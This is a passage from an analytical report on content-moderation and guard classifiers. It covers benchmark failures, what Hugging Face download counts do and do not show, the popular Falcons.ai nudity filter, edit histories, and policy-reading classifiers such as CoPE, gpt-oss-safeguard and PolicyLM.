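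The last of those steps is probably not progress, because the smallest Llama Guard 3's scores look a lot like guessing. Its F1 stayed between 0.47 and 0.55 in all 27 categories, while Llama Guard 2's ranged from 0.05 to 0.82. If half of the items were harmful, tossing a coin would give an F1 of 0.5, and flagging everything would give 0.67.

Chatbots have also become agents, which carry out multi-step tasks using other software. *StepGuard* (2026) tested guard models on records of such tasks. The average F1 over three benchmarks was 0.157 for Llama Guard 3 8B and 0.191 for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard, compared with 0.844 for GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model. The two guards were 47% and 55% accurate, respectively. They evidently missed most of the unsafe tasks, but their developers had built them to judge conversations.

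### The reclaimed-slur audit

Operators also use chatbot guard models to moderate social media posts. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested this use on 300 posts that each contained one of three slurs, against Black people, gay people or women. At least five members of the affected community had labelled each post. By majority vote, about 59% of the posts used the slur in a reclaimed sense, as an expression of pride or belonging.

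The audit tested four moderation systems alongside general models. A "safe" verdict from Llama Guard 3 or WildGuard counted as "reclaimed" and an "unsafe" one as "derogatory". Agreement with the community's labels, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement. For the slur against Black people, nearly every system scored below zero. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post as harmful.

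Fine-tuning for moderation made no consistent difference. Llama Guard 3 beat Llama 3.1 by only 0.01 in F1. ShieldGemma did better than Gemma 2, but GPT-4o did slightly better than OpenAI's moderation service. The WildGuard comparison is less informative because Chance and Chang paired it with WildLlama, although *TRACE* lists a Mistral model as WildGuard's base.

Instructing ShieldGemma that reclaimed use is not a violation raised its F1 from 0.45 to 0.64. Chance and Chang attribute the gain to lower scores for all posts and see no improvement in distinguishing reclaimed from derogatory use. But the average score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts and 0.06 for derogatory ones, so the instruction may have helped the model distinguish them a little. They say Llama Guard 3 can't be steered this way, but they didn't try rewriting its hate category, which Meta's template allows.

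The comparison was also somewhat unfair to the models. The annotators were asked to assume that the writer belonged to the group, but the basic prompt for the general models didn't include this assumption. People may see a post as friendly when a member of the group writes it but as an attack when an outsider does. This could explain some of the disagreement, but it hardly explains WildGuard's tendency to flag everything. A platform that switched from Perspective to WildGuard would probably silence many of the people it meant to protect.

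All the open guard models in the audit date from 2024, so it can't show whether Llama Guard 4, Qwen3Guard or Shieldstral would do better.

### Ageing or familiar benchmarks

Most of these failures probably existed on the day of release, though weak results on new data can look like ageing. "Haircut" had its financial meaning long before 2024, and people had been reclaiming the three slurs for decades. Nearly half of the audit's posts come from Vidgen and colleagues' 2020 dataset and so predate every guard model in the test. None of these studies used a time-split test.

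There is better evidence that the older tests resembled the training data. The clearest case is ExpGuard, which lost nearly its whole lead on prompts. In the same paper's tests on replies, BeaverDam, a guard published with the BeaverTails dataset, scored an F1 of 0.899 on that dataset and 0.584 on HarmBench. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested ten guard models and reports a 57.2% drop in performance on prompts that didn't come from public benchmarks. It suggests that benchmark prompts had leaked into the training data, but the new prompts may also have been harder, so the drop alone can't establish a leak.

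The agent results come closest to showing real ageing. An operator who installed Llama Guard 3 for a chatbot in 2024 and has since turned the chatbot into an agent now sends the guard inputs it wasn't trained to handle. But Qwen3Guard, which is a year newer, did almost as badly, so switching to a more recent conversation guard would have helped this operator very little.

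## From 2023: what download counts and edit histories show

Researchers write most about the newest guard models, but programs download some older, smaller safety classifiers far more often. The most downloaded one on Hugging Face appears to be a nudity filter from a little-known company called Falcons.ai. Hugging Face counted 50.8 million downloads of it in February 2025, though this doesn't show how many people or computers were using it.

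### What counts as a download

Hugging Face adds one to a model's download count whenever a program requests a certain file from the model's page, usually a small settings file called config.json. It counts only one file because a large model may be split into dozens, and counting them all would inflate the total. The request counts even if the program already has the weights and is only checking for a newer version, so a server that restarts 100 times a day can add 100 downloads without fetching the weights again.

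The February figure works out to 1.8 million requests a day. These requests could have come from 1.8 million people who each loaded the filter once a day, or from 6,300 programs that each started every five minutes.

Automated tests also add to download counts. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of vLLM, a popular program for running language models. Its developers' tests download OPT-125M, a small language model from Meta that few people use.

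To reduce this effect, Longpre's team used Hugging Face's internal logs, counted only one download per user per day, and found 2.2 billion downloads between June 2020 and August 2025. *Model statistics of the 50 most downloaded entities on Hugging Face* (Bourdois, 2025) reports 45.4 billion from the public counters as of 1 October 2025. The dates differ slightly, and Longpre's team left out models with under 200 downloads, but those account for only 2.4% of the total. So roughly 19 out of 20 downloads on the public counters seem to be repeat requests.

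Download counts also miss a lot of use. A company that saves a classifier on its own servers and runs it offline adds one download, however many images it then checks. Many copies of the image generator Stable Diffusion include its safety checker in a subfolder, so downloading a copy adds nothing to the checker's own count. Detoxify's library fetches its weights from GitHub, and Hugging Face doesn't count those downloads either.

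A high download count shows that software somewhere still requests the model, but not how many people depend on it, how many items it classifies or whether anyone has checked the results. A tenfold difference between two classifiers is probably meaningful, but a 20% difference could come from one company's badly configured server.

### A small share of models with most of the downloads

In its spring report, Hugging Face (2026) attributed 49.6% of all downloads to the 200 most downloaded models, about 0.01% of those on the site. The figure seems to come from Longpre and colleagues, several of whom work at Hugging Face, but they calculated it for the 2,875 models that were among the 200 most downloaded in at least one of 265 weeks. That is about 0.15% of the models then on the site, so downloads were still very concentrated, though less than the spring report suggests.

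Public download counts are more uneven. Bourdois found that 1,000 models accounted for 78% of all downloads, probably because automated programs keep requesting the same few models.

Hugging Face's summer report found that 1.5% of repositories had 99.2% of downloads, and that 85.6% of models had fewer than 200 downloads in their lifetime. *State of Open Models in 2026* (theCUBE Research, 2026) gives the same figures. With 2.96 million repositories on the site, 1.5% is still about 44,000 models, which leaves users many to choose from.

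The spring report's figure, that only about half of models had fewer than 200 downloads, can't be measuring the same thing as the summer one, so comparing them doesn't show that concentration is rising. Longpre and colleagues found 851,000 models with at least 200 downloads by August 2025, while the summer figures imply about 426,000 a year later. A model's lifetime download count can't go down, and although some developers delete their models, they are very unlikely to have deleted half of the popular ones.

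Longpre and colleagues offer a more consistent picture over time. One of their measures is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which economists use to measure market concentration. It adds up the squares of the market shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The index would be 1 if one developer had every download and 0.01 if 100 developers had equal shares. Squaring the shares makes the index depend mostly on the largest ones, so the team also used the Gini coefficient, which compares all developers.

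Both measures showed that the market had become less concentrated. Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40% to 60% of downloads, and the top 100 developers had over 90%. The share of downloads going to developers outside the top 20 has since grown from about 20% to more than half. The researchers suspect that DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen models may be starting a new round of concentration.

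We can learn little about old classifiers from these trends, because the researchers counted a download only if the model was less than a year old. They reasoned that a better version usually appears within a year, and that later downloads come mostly from outdated software that loads a model without using it. This cutoff is sensible for studying which new models people choose, but an automated download of a safety classifier may be real use. For example, a moderation server might download a classifier when it restarts every night and then check thousands of photographs, and its mistakes would affect the people who posted them.

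Old models dominate download rankings that include models of every age. In the first seven months of 2026, 13 of the 25 most downloaded models dated from 2022 and none from 2026, according to the Chinese business site 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026). Some of the 13 may be older, because Hugging Face gives 2 March 2022 as the creation date of every model uploaded before it began recording dates.

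The newest models are far behind in downloads. Meta's Muse Glimmer, released in August 2026, had 1.25 million downloads by the time of Hugging Face's autumn report, according to 凤凰网's summary, *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026). In February 2025, Falcons.ai's filter got that many downloads in about 17 hours.

### How the safety classifiers compare

Bourdois ranked the 50 companies, groups and individuals with the most downloads and published their shares by country and type. His figures are detailed enough to work out limits on the downloads of many safety classifiers, though he didn't list totals for individual ones.

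Falcons.ai was in tenth place, just above BAAI, a Beijing research institute and the only Chinese non-profit in the ranking. Non-profits had 3.8% of the 36.45 billion downloads in the top 50, and China had 57.5% of the non-profits' share:

36.45 billion × 0.038 × 0.575 ≈ 0.8 billion

Falcons.ai must therefore have had at least 0.8 billion downloads, 99% of them for the nudity filter. Applying the same method to Jonatas Grosman, a speech-model developer in eighth place, gives an upper limit of about 1.6 billion. The table gives limits for other classifiers, worked out in similar ways. They are lifetime totals from the public counters, so they include repeat requests.

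| Classifier | Published | Downloads by 1 October 2025 | Source of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcons.ai's nudity filter | 2023 | 0.8 to 1.6 billion | Its place in the ranking |
| Llama Guard, all versions | 2023 to 2025 | under 620 million | All Meta models above 1 billion parameters |
| ShieldGemma | 2024 | under 190 million | All Google models above 1 billion parameters |
| Stable Diffusion safety checker | 2022 | under 160 million | All models from CompVis, its publisher |
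| Nvidia's Aegis guards | from 2024 | under 160 million | All Nvidia models |
| Detoxify, all models | 2020 to 2021 | under 130 million | Unitary was outside the top 50 |
| Granite Guardian | from 2024 | under 130 million | IBM was outside the top 50 |
| WildGuard | 2024 | under 110 million | Half of its publisher's downloads were for another model |

Most of the true figures must be far below these limits. Meta's 620 million, for example, includes downloads of all its larger chat models. So Falcons.ai's filter had more downloads than Llama Guard and those models combined.

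Even if every other classifier had reached its upper limit, the nudity filter would have at least a third of the downloads in the table, and the top three classifiers would have at least three-fifths. The real shares are probably much higher. These shares cover only the eight entries in the table and leave out the hate-speech filter that Hugging Face's "evaluate" library uses by default. Meta published that filter in an account with many popular small models, so Bourdois's figures give no useful upper limit for it.

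Size probably explains much of the difference. Among the top 50 models whose size is known, those with fewer than a billion parameters accounted for 92.5% of downloads. The nudity filter has about 86 million parameters, so it can run on an ordinary computer and check each image as someone uploads it. A guard model with 8 billion parameters usually needs a graphics processor, and a company might run a single copy of it for all its services.

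### Falcons.ai's filter

The filter sorts images into "normal" and "nsfw" and returns a score for each class. Falcons.ai started from a vision transformer, a neural network that cuts an image into small squares and learns how they relate to one another. Google had trained this network on millions of general images, and Falcons.ai fine-tuned it on about 80,000 images of its own.

The company reports an accuracy of about 98% but has not published its training or test images. Outsiders can test the filter on other pictures, but they can't check whether the two sets closely resembled each other, or what the company told people to label as "nsfw". If the filter flags too many beach photographs, they can't look up how many such photographs were in the training data.

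This kind of secrecy has become more common. Longpre and colleagues found that models with available training data accounted for 79.3% of downloads in 2022 but 39% in 2025. Developers of a nudity filter have a decent reason to keep the images private, because publishing 80,000 pictures, many of them pornographic, would raise problems of consent and copyright. Yahoo withheld its images too. A company could still publish its labelling instructions and its test results broken down by image type, which would help users without exposing anyone.

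When pornographic images are rare, a filter with 98% accuracy can also be wrong about most of the images it flags. If they make up 1% of uploads and the filter is right about 98% of each class, two out of three flagged images will be harmless. A site could tolerate that if it blurred flagged images until the viewer clicked on them, but not if it automatically closed people's accounts.

The filter seems to have become popular without much publicity. Falcons.ai had about 350 followers on Hugging Face in October 2025. When a reader was surprised by how high the filter ranked, Bourdois replied that he didn't know who was using it so heavily. He had spent weeks analysing download figures, so an ordinary developer who sees the number on the model's page is unlikely to know either.

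In May 2024, a user opened a discussion titled *Will a bigger model be trained?*, and the company replied the same day, "Not in the works currently". A bigger model wouldn't necessarily have been better, and the answer doesn't rule out later changes. But the filter was already popular by then, and the exchange suggests that popularity alone hadn't given its developers a strong reason to replace it. They aren't paid for downloads and may know as little about the users as Bourdois does.

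### Popularity and accuracy

*Model Hubs and Beyond* (Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues, 2025) tested whether very popular models are good, as a developer could reasonably assume, since thousands of others have presumably tried them. The study looked at sentiment models, which label a text as positive, neutral or negative. The researchers found 1,207 of these on Hugging Face in August 2024 and tested the 500 most popular. The top 100 had over 99.99% of the downloads.

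The study used tweets, Amazon reviews and sentences from financial news, and sorted the test items by difficulty according to how confidently another model had learned them. The table gives the rank correlations between each measure of popularity and F1 on the easy items. A correlation of 1 would mean the more popular model was always better, and 0 no relation.

| Models ranked by | Tweets | Amazon reviews | Financial news |
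|---|---|---|---|
| Downloads | 0.270 | 0.255 | 0.196 |
| Likes | 0.164 | 0.136 | 0.187 |
| Most recent edit | −0.136 | −0.087 | −0.098 |

Downloads were the best guide of the three, but still a weak one. Even with a correlation of 0.27, popularity accounts for only about 7% of the variation in the models' performance ranks. Recently edited models seem to have done slightly worse (the negative numbers in the last row), though the effect is tiny and the Amazon result could be chance.

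The researchers then fine-tuned every model on part of each dataset and tested them again. The more popular models did slightly worse on easy items, if there was any difference, and slightly better on hard ones. Download counts would therefore be almost no help to a developer choosing which classifier to retrain on new examples.

Some of the poor results come from unfair tests. The paper's example of a popular model that did badly, german-sentiment-bert, ranked twelfth by downloads but 266th by F1 on easy tweets. The model is for German text and the tweets were in English, so its users may have chosen well. The test may also have overstated how well other models perform, since most of those that named their training data were trained on one of the same three datasets. The researchers therefore collected new posts from Reddit. The models generally did badly on these, and the link between popularity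 and performance was again weak.

The study also compared model cards with the models' actual performance and found that about 88% of developers overstated their results. A developer can overstate results without being dishonest, by testing on data that closely resembles the training data. Around 80% of the cards lacked detailed information about the model, its training and its evaluation, and 96% had none on bias, risks or limitations. More popular models tended to have more complete cards, so popularity may be a slightly better guide to documentation than to accuracy.

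Sentiment is a different task from detecting abuse or nudity, but users of safety classifiers face the same difficulty. They see a download count and the developer's score, and would need their own labelled examples to check whether either reflects how well the classifier works. Studies of safety classifiers also tend to start from the popular ones. Tonneau and colleagues, for example, tested the most downloaded hate-speech classifiers, so their study couldn't show whether a less popular one would have done better.

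### What an edit history can show

Each model on Hugging Face has a public edit history made up of "commits". A commit is a saved set of changes to one or more files, with a short message such as "Update README.md". The history seems a better guide to upkeep than the download count, because it records what the developers did.

Castaño, Franch and colleagues (2023) collected data on more than 380,000 models in November 2023 for *Analyzing the Evolution and Maintenance of ML Models on Hugging Face*. They trained a language model to use commit messages to sort commits into three traditional categories of software maintenance. Corrective commits fix faults, perfective ones improve something that already works, and adaptive ones adjust the model to a change in its surroundings, such as a new software library.

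They also divided models into a high-maintenance and a low-maintenance group, using a method that puts models with similar histories together. It took account of six features:

- the total number of commits
- the number of commits per month
- the average time between commits
- the longest period without a commit
- the number of people who contributed
- the share of users' discussions that had been closed

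This is a practical way to compare hundreds of thousands of models, and a user could use it to judge whether anyone is likely to answer a question. But none of the six features records whether the weights changed, or whether a change made the classifier more accurate. For example, Unitary's later fixes to Detoxify's original model would make it look better maintained, even though the weights stayed the same.

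The last feature can give odd results. The user who asked about a bigger nudity filter closed the discussion after learning that no new model was planned, so the refusal counts as successful maintenance. Leaving the discussion open for a year while training a better model would have counted against Falcons.ai.

A user can check a model's upkeep by looking at the history of its weight files, which usually have names such as "pytorch_model.bin" or "model.safetensors". If a weight file has changed since release, the user can download both versions and run them on a few hundred recent items. If the scores are identical, the developer probably only converted the file. Different scores mean a real change, but the user needs correct labels to find out whether it was an improvement.

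The absence of commits is easier to interpret. If nobody has changed the weight files since 2021, the published classifier has had no further training, regardless of other activity on its page. It may still work well, as some of the time-split tests on abuse filters showed.

Publishing new models is another sign that a developer is still active. Of the 16 individuals in Bourdois's ranking, only six had published any in 2025. Grosman, the most downloaded of the 16, had published nothing new for three years. Most of the companies and universities were still active, but Bourdois warns that companies could also decide to stop.

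### Six weeks of attention, years of downloads

Hugging Face's spring report cites a study by Choksi and colleagues, *The Brief and Wondrous Life of Open Models*, which found that engagement with a model peaks almost immediately after release, then declines, and lasts about six weeks on average. The report concludes that developers have to update their models often to stay relevant. Yet the download rankings are full of models from 2022 and earlier.

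The two findings are compatible because attention and downloads come from different sources. People who hear about a new model visit its page, try it and perhaps click "like". Downloads come largely from programs set up long ago. In 2026, only one model was among both the 25 most liked and the 25 most downloaded.

The number of downloads per like varies widely between models. At the low extreme, Kimi K3, a very large language model from China released in July 2026, had about 60. At the high extreme, All-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small model that turns sentences into numbers for search engines, had about 300,000, with 1.55 billion downloads in seven months and 5,156 likes. Falcons.ai's filter had 176 likes in June 2024.

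A simple calculation shows how brief attention can lead to years of downloads. If N programs use a model and each requests it r times a day, then

daily downloads = N × r

Suppose developers build a new classifier into 1,000 programs a week for six weeks, then stop adding it to new ones. Each program requests the model 100 times a day, so daily downloads reach 600,000. If 1% of the programs shut down or switch to another model each week, about 3,800 of the original 6,000 are still running a year after release. They produce 380,000 downloads a day, although no new program has adopted the classifier in more than ten months.

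Defaults strengthen this effect. A developer who uses the toxicity measurement in "evaluate" without naming a classifier gets the Dynabench hate-speech filter, and may never learn its name. The original Stable Diffusion program loaded CompVis's safety checker automatically. In both cases, the makers of a popular program chose the classifier, and thousands of people downloaded it without comparing alternatives.

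Dependencies work similarly but are harder to see. If a forum program uses an image-upload tool that uses a nudity filter, the forum's owner depends on the filter without having installed it. To replace the filter, the owner would have to modify the tool or wait for its developers to do so. theCUBE Research puts this in commercial terms: "launch momentum is temporary, but integration creates persistence".

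Even when the owner knows about the filter, switching takes work, which is easy to postpone because a stale filter causes no error messages. Developers of chat models face more pressure because their users notice when a rival model writes better code or answers more questions correctly. A person who uploads a photograph doesn't see what the filter missed in other people's photographs.

Safety classifiers therefore seem to face little of the pressure to update that Hugging Face describes. A stale filter can stay among the site's most downloaded models for years, and a high download count is not evidence that it is still accurate.

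AI agents may distort the download counts further. They created about one in seven new repositories on Hugging Face in September 2026, according to the summary of the company's autumn report, and they can also search for and download models. If they choose by popularity, as many people do, a model that is popular because of old defaults will gain even more downloads.

### One popular filter or many

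When many sites rely on the same classifier, they share its mistakes. If five sites use the same filter and it misses 10% of prohibited images, those same images can get through on all five.

| | All five sites use the same filter | Five filters with unrelated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the image appears on at least one site | 10% | 41% |
| Chance that it appears on all five | 10% | 0.001% |
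| Average number of sites on which it appears | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The average is the same in both cases. When sites use different filters, more images get through on at least one site, but hardly any get through on all of them. A shared filter blocks most images everywhere and lets the rest through everywhere. Which is worse depends on the harm. A private photograph posted to humiliate a former partner does serious damage on even one site, so using different filters gives the victim little protection, but spam is a nuisance mainly when it appears everywhere.

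The same arithmetic applies to false alarms, where a shared filter is harder to defend. If the filter mistakes a breastfeeding photograph for pornography, the mother can't post it on any of the five sites. If the sites used different filters whose errors were unrelated, she could almost certainly post it on at least one.

Attackers also gain more from beating a filter that many sites share. Anyone can download Falcons.ai's weights and try thousands of small changes to an image in private until the filter scores it as normal. The altered image should then get past the filter on every site that uses the same weights and a similar threshold. If the sites used five different filters, the attacker would have to do more work, although an image that fools one network often fools others.

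Using different filters gives less protection than the right-hand column suggests, because their errors are related. Many toxicity classifiers were trained on comments that Jigsaw published for its contests, so a site that replaces one with another may keep many of the same blind spots. Download counts don't show this concentration. Ten classifiers with a tenth of the downloads each would look like healthy competition even if all ten had been trained on the same labels.

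The best argument for concentration is that testing a filter carefully, for example by labelling 20,000 images and studying its errors, takes as much work when it has ten users as when it has 10,000. If researchers can do only one thorough audit of a nudity filter, Falcons.ai's is the obvious choice, because its errors probably affect the most people. They wouldn't need the company's permission, since the weights are public. They could also repeat the test every year on new images. If the weights stayed the same, any decline in performance would have to come from the images or the labels.

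An audit helps users only if they hear about the results or the developer acts on them. Programs that check Hugging Face every time they start normally load the latest version, so if Falcons.ai published better weights under the same name, many of its users could have them within a day. They would get a bad update just as quickly, or a malicious one if someone broke into the company's account. Version pinning protects against both, but a site that uses it won't get the improvement until someone there installs it.

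## From 2025: classifiers that read a written policy, and shared upkeep

Detoxify's definition of abuse is fixed in its weights, so changing it requires retraining the model. A policy-reading classifier takes the written rules as input, along with the text to be classified. When a new slur appears or a site changes its rules on swearing, someone can edit the policy, and the model applies it to the next post without retraining. Developers have published several of these classifiers since 2025, and a non-profit called ROOST distributes some of them.

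### Teaching a model to use the rules

A model can appear to follow a written policy while ignoring it. Most hate-speech policies prohibit roughly the same posts, so a model that relied on a general idea of hate speech would get most answers right under any of them. It would fail mainly where a site's rules were unusual or had just changed.

In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent this by training their model on policies that contradict each other. For example, a demeaning remark about a religious group breaks a strict policy against all such remarks, but not a lenient one that covers only threats of violence. The same post therefore appears in the training data with both labels, and the model can label it correctly both times only by using the policy.

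This works only if each policy is unambiguous. To find vague wording, the team used a language model to rephrase each policy without changing its meaning, then used a GPT-4-based labelling tool to apply both versions to the same posts. People read only the posts that received different labels, then corrected the labels and revised the policy. The team repeated this until the two sets of labels matched with an F1 above 0.9. The finished data cover seven topics, including harassment and drug sales, with at least five policies on each.

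The team fine-tuned Gemma 2, a Google model with 9 billion parameters, on these data. The resulting model, CoPE, outputs a single 0 or 1 in under a fifth of a second on a data-centre graphics processor.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. It follows Safety Reasoner, an internal OpenAI model. OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner to label texts under given policies and rewarded consistent judgements, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI*. An operator puts the policy in the system message, which holds standing instructions. In Mozilla.ai's version, described in *gpt-oss-safeguard*, the reply ends with "VIOLATION" or "SAFE".

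The written reasoning may help a moderator understand a verdict, but it isn't a reliable record of which rule the model applied. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) warns that the reasoning can include invented content that doesn't match the policy.

PolicyLM, from the company Musubi, omits the reasoning step to run faster. *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models* (Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak, 2026) describes a version with 1.7 billion parameters that scores a text from 0 to 1 in several categories at once, fast enough for live chat. In a smaller version, PolicyLM-1B, the operator gives each category a name and a rule or two. Software joins the categories and the text into one string, with a marker before each category, and the model computes a score at each marker.

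### The developers' own tests

All the results in this part come from developers testing their own models. OpenAI used an internal test that applied several policies at once, a set of moderation examples it had published in 2022, and ToxicChat, a 2023 collection of chatbot prompts.

| Model | All policies right | 2022 examples, F1 | ToxicChat, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 0.829 | 0.793 |
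| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 0.829 | 0.799 |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 0.828 | 0.813 |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 43.2% | 0.798 | 0.810 |
| gpt-oss-120b, before safety fine-tuning | 32.5% | 0.804 | 0.767 |
| gpt-oss-20b, before safety fine-tuning | 32.1% | 0.787 | 0.759 |

The first column understates accuracy on individual policies, because a model gets credit for a text only if its verdict is right under every policy. If there were ten policies and the errors were independent, 46.3% would mean about 92.6% accuracy on each policy. The larger model's jump from 32.5% to 46.3% would then be a gain of only about three percentage points per policy, roughly in line with the gains on the other two tests.

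The ToxicChat scores are still impressive because OpenAI used only a short handwritten policy, while the small model that Lin and colleagues trained on half of ToxicChat had an F1 of 0.72. The comparison may reverse with more labels, since OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still beat gpt-oss-safeguard.

CoPE's results depend heavily on the test set. The table gives F1.

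| Test | CoPE | GPT-4o | Llama Guard 3 8B | ShieldGemma 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, own test set | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Hate speech, outside dataset | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Sexual content, own test set | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| Self-harm, own test set | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.78 |

On hate speech, CoPE's lead over Llama Guard 3 shrank from 17 points to one when the examples came from an outside dataset. That dataset may use a fairly ordinary definition of hate, which a guard model with fixed categories can handle, or CoPE may have benefited from test policies that resembled its training policies. The team kept the test policies out of the training data, but those policies were variations on the same seven topics, so the results don't show how well CoPE would follow a rule about an unrelated topic.

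In October 2026, Zentropi, the company behind CoPE, released CoPE-B-S1, which can check a post against many policies in one pass. Zentropi's *Meet CoPE-B-S1* (2026) reports that it scored 0.766 on the company's own test of how closely models follow the rules they are given, compared with 0.634 for the previous version. The table combines scores from that test with prices from Zentropi's *Our Birthday Present to the Trust & Safety Community* (2026). The costs are for checking a million comments of 100 tokens (word fragments) each against a policy of 1,000 tokens.

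| Model | Score on Zentropi's test | Cost of reading a million comments |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.777 | $2,750 |
| CoPE-B-S1 | 0.766 | $11 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.724 | $33 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.516 | $5,500 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.045 | $198 |

Models that write out their reasoning cost more than this, because operators also pay for the text the models generate. Zentropi is giving away the first two trillion tokens, enough for about 1.8 billion such comments. Llama Guard 4's low score fits *TRACE*'s judgement that Llama Guard doesn't support user-defined categories.

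Anyone can run these models on their own hardware instead. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard needs a single H100, an expensive data-centre processor, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*. The smaller one fits on a graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory, TechInformed reports.

ROOST's announcement of PolicyLM contains no accuracy figures. An independent comparison of all three models on the same unfamiliar policies would be much more useful than any of the tests above. ROOST and Musubi announced a small step toward this, a workshop on 27 October 2026 where people would run their own rules through several open models. ROOST's *Does a model follow your rules?* (2026) asked each participant to bring three to five examples, which is enough to reveal interesting disagreements but too few to estimate accuracy.

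### Adding a coded word

Suppose some members of a town's forum start calling immigrants "pigeons" to get past the filter. The forum's policy already prohibits demeaning people because of their ethnicity, religion or immigration status. The administrator adds two sentences:

- Prohibited: calling immigrants "pigeons" to demean them or demand their removal.
- Allowed: posts about birds, and posts that repeat the insult to report or criticise it.

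| Post | Likely verdict before | Correct verdict after |
|---|---|---|
| "Another busload of pigeons. Send them home." | Allowed | Prohibited |
| "Pigeons keep nesting on my balcony. How do I get rid of them?" | Allowed | Allowed |
| "A man at the bus stop called my mum a pigeon." | Allowed | Allowed |
| "P1geons everywhere since the new flats opened." | Allowed | Probably prohibited |

A word list with "pigeon" on it would block the first three posts and miss the fourth. Retraining a classifier like Detoxify would take hundreds of labelled examples, which the forum may not have yet. With a policy-reading classifier, the administrator can edit the policy in minutes, then run it on a few hundred old posts to check that correct verdicts haven't changed.

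Whether the edit works depends on the model. In Baseten's *PolicyLM-1B*, Musubi warns that the model "does not reliably track single-clause edits" and that its output depends mostly on the post itself. The first post's score might rise from 0.05 to 0.10, still below the default threshold of 0.115 for custom policies. Musubi also says the model can miss rare or disguised terms, and recommends adding a word list if an operator needs to catch them all. These warnings concern the smaller model, and the 1.7-billion-parameter version may do better.

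Editing the policy can also have no effect if a forum saves money by running the large model on only some posts. OpenAI uses smaller, faster classifiers to choose which content Safety Reasoner checks. If a forum did the same, and the first classifier classified the post as being about birds, the post would never reach the model with the new policy. The forum could fix this by sending every post that contains "pigeon" to the second model, so the old word list would still be useful.

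### What still goes out of date

Someone has to notice the new word first. If people post it n times a day, the number of posts missed is

missed posts = n × (days until someone notices + days until the fix)

If a forum gets 30 posts a day of a new kind of abuse and its moderators take 60 days to notice, it misses 2,430 posts if it then needs 21 days to retrain its filter. If it can instead edit a written policy in a day, it misses 1,830, only 25% fewer. If the moderators notice within five days, editing the policy reduces the number of missed posts from 780 to 180, or by 77%. Editing a policy therefore helps most on sites where people already watch for new abuse. Software isn't yet a dependable substitute for these people. When Franzese and colleagues used two versions of Gemini 3 to find ordinary words that had become insults, the two versions mostly found different words.

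Defining "pigeon" also doesn't update the rest of the model's vocabulary or help it interpret an unfamiliar joke or event elsewhere in the same post. The administrator could keep adding definitions, but PolicyLM-1B has room for only 2,048 tokens, shared between the policy and the post. If each new term and its exceptions take 40 tokens, 25 terms fill about half of that space.

PolicyLM-1B and gpt-oss-safeguard cannot process meme images either, because they accept only text. Chakrabarti and colleagues tested CoPE only on text in American English.

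Frequent edits also mean that results from before and after an edit aren't comparable, a problem Perspective API's users had too. If a forum flags twice as many posts after editing its policy in June, it can run the new policy on May's posts, provided it has kept them, to see whether the edit caused the increase. It should also save every version of the policy, which Hartmann and colleagues say few people do.

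Software can now edit the policies too. Zentropi's *Optimizing our Policy Optimizers* (2026) describes a tool that writes many versions of a policy, tests each on labelled examples and keeps the best. This could save moderators a lot of drafting. But the more versions the tool tries, the more likely one is to do well by chance, so an operator should set aside some labelled examples for a final check. The examples must also be recent. If moderators labelled them before "pigeon" became an insult, the tool may well remove the policy's sentence about it.

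### General language models as replacements

A site can also give its rules to a general language model, as Discourse advised its users to do when Jigsaw announced the end of Perspective. AI companies release new models every few months, trained on more recent text, so a forum gets a model that covers newer vocabulary without paying for training. In OpenAI's tests above, GPT-5 did slightly better than gpt-oss-safeguard on ToxicChat and slightly worse on the other two.

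Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, ran a much larger test on 1.25 million comments from Civil Comments, an archive of news-site comments. They counted a comment as toxic if at least half of its crowd raters called it toxic. Claude Haiku 5.5, a small Anthropic model, labelled every comment using the definitions given to the raters, so the study also tested its ability to follow a written rule.

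The last column of the table gives each model's highest possible precision, measured against the crowd. If the crowd considers 7.6 comments in 100 toxic and Haiku flags 22, at most 7.6 of the 22 can be right.

| Labeller | Share of comments flagged | Highest possible precision |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd | 7.6% | |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 22% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 27% | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57% | 13% |

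Stricter thresholds don't solve the problem. Yue and Vance also asked Haiku to score a sample of about 60,000 comments from 0 to 100, then flagged the highest-scoring comments, up to the number the crowd had flagged. Agreement with the crowd, measured by Cohen's kappa, was then 0.31 for Haiku and 0.26 for Google's Gemma 3. At these flag rates, a kappa of 0.31 means that Haiku found about 36% of the comments the crowd considered toxic, and about 36% of its flags matched the crowd's. For Gemma, both figures are about 32%.

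The crowd can be wrong, since most comments had only four raters, and Haiku may reasonably apply a stricter standard. But its tendency to flag harmless comments that contain the word "you" is hard to defend. Haiku flagged "I recommend you also read this awesome article" as toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" instead of "you". Among comments that the crowd considered harmless, it flagged 12% of those without "you" and 51% of those that used it four or more times. For a single human rater, the figures were 6% and 10%. All seven language models in the study had this fault to some degree.

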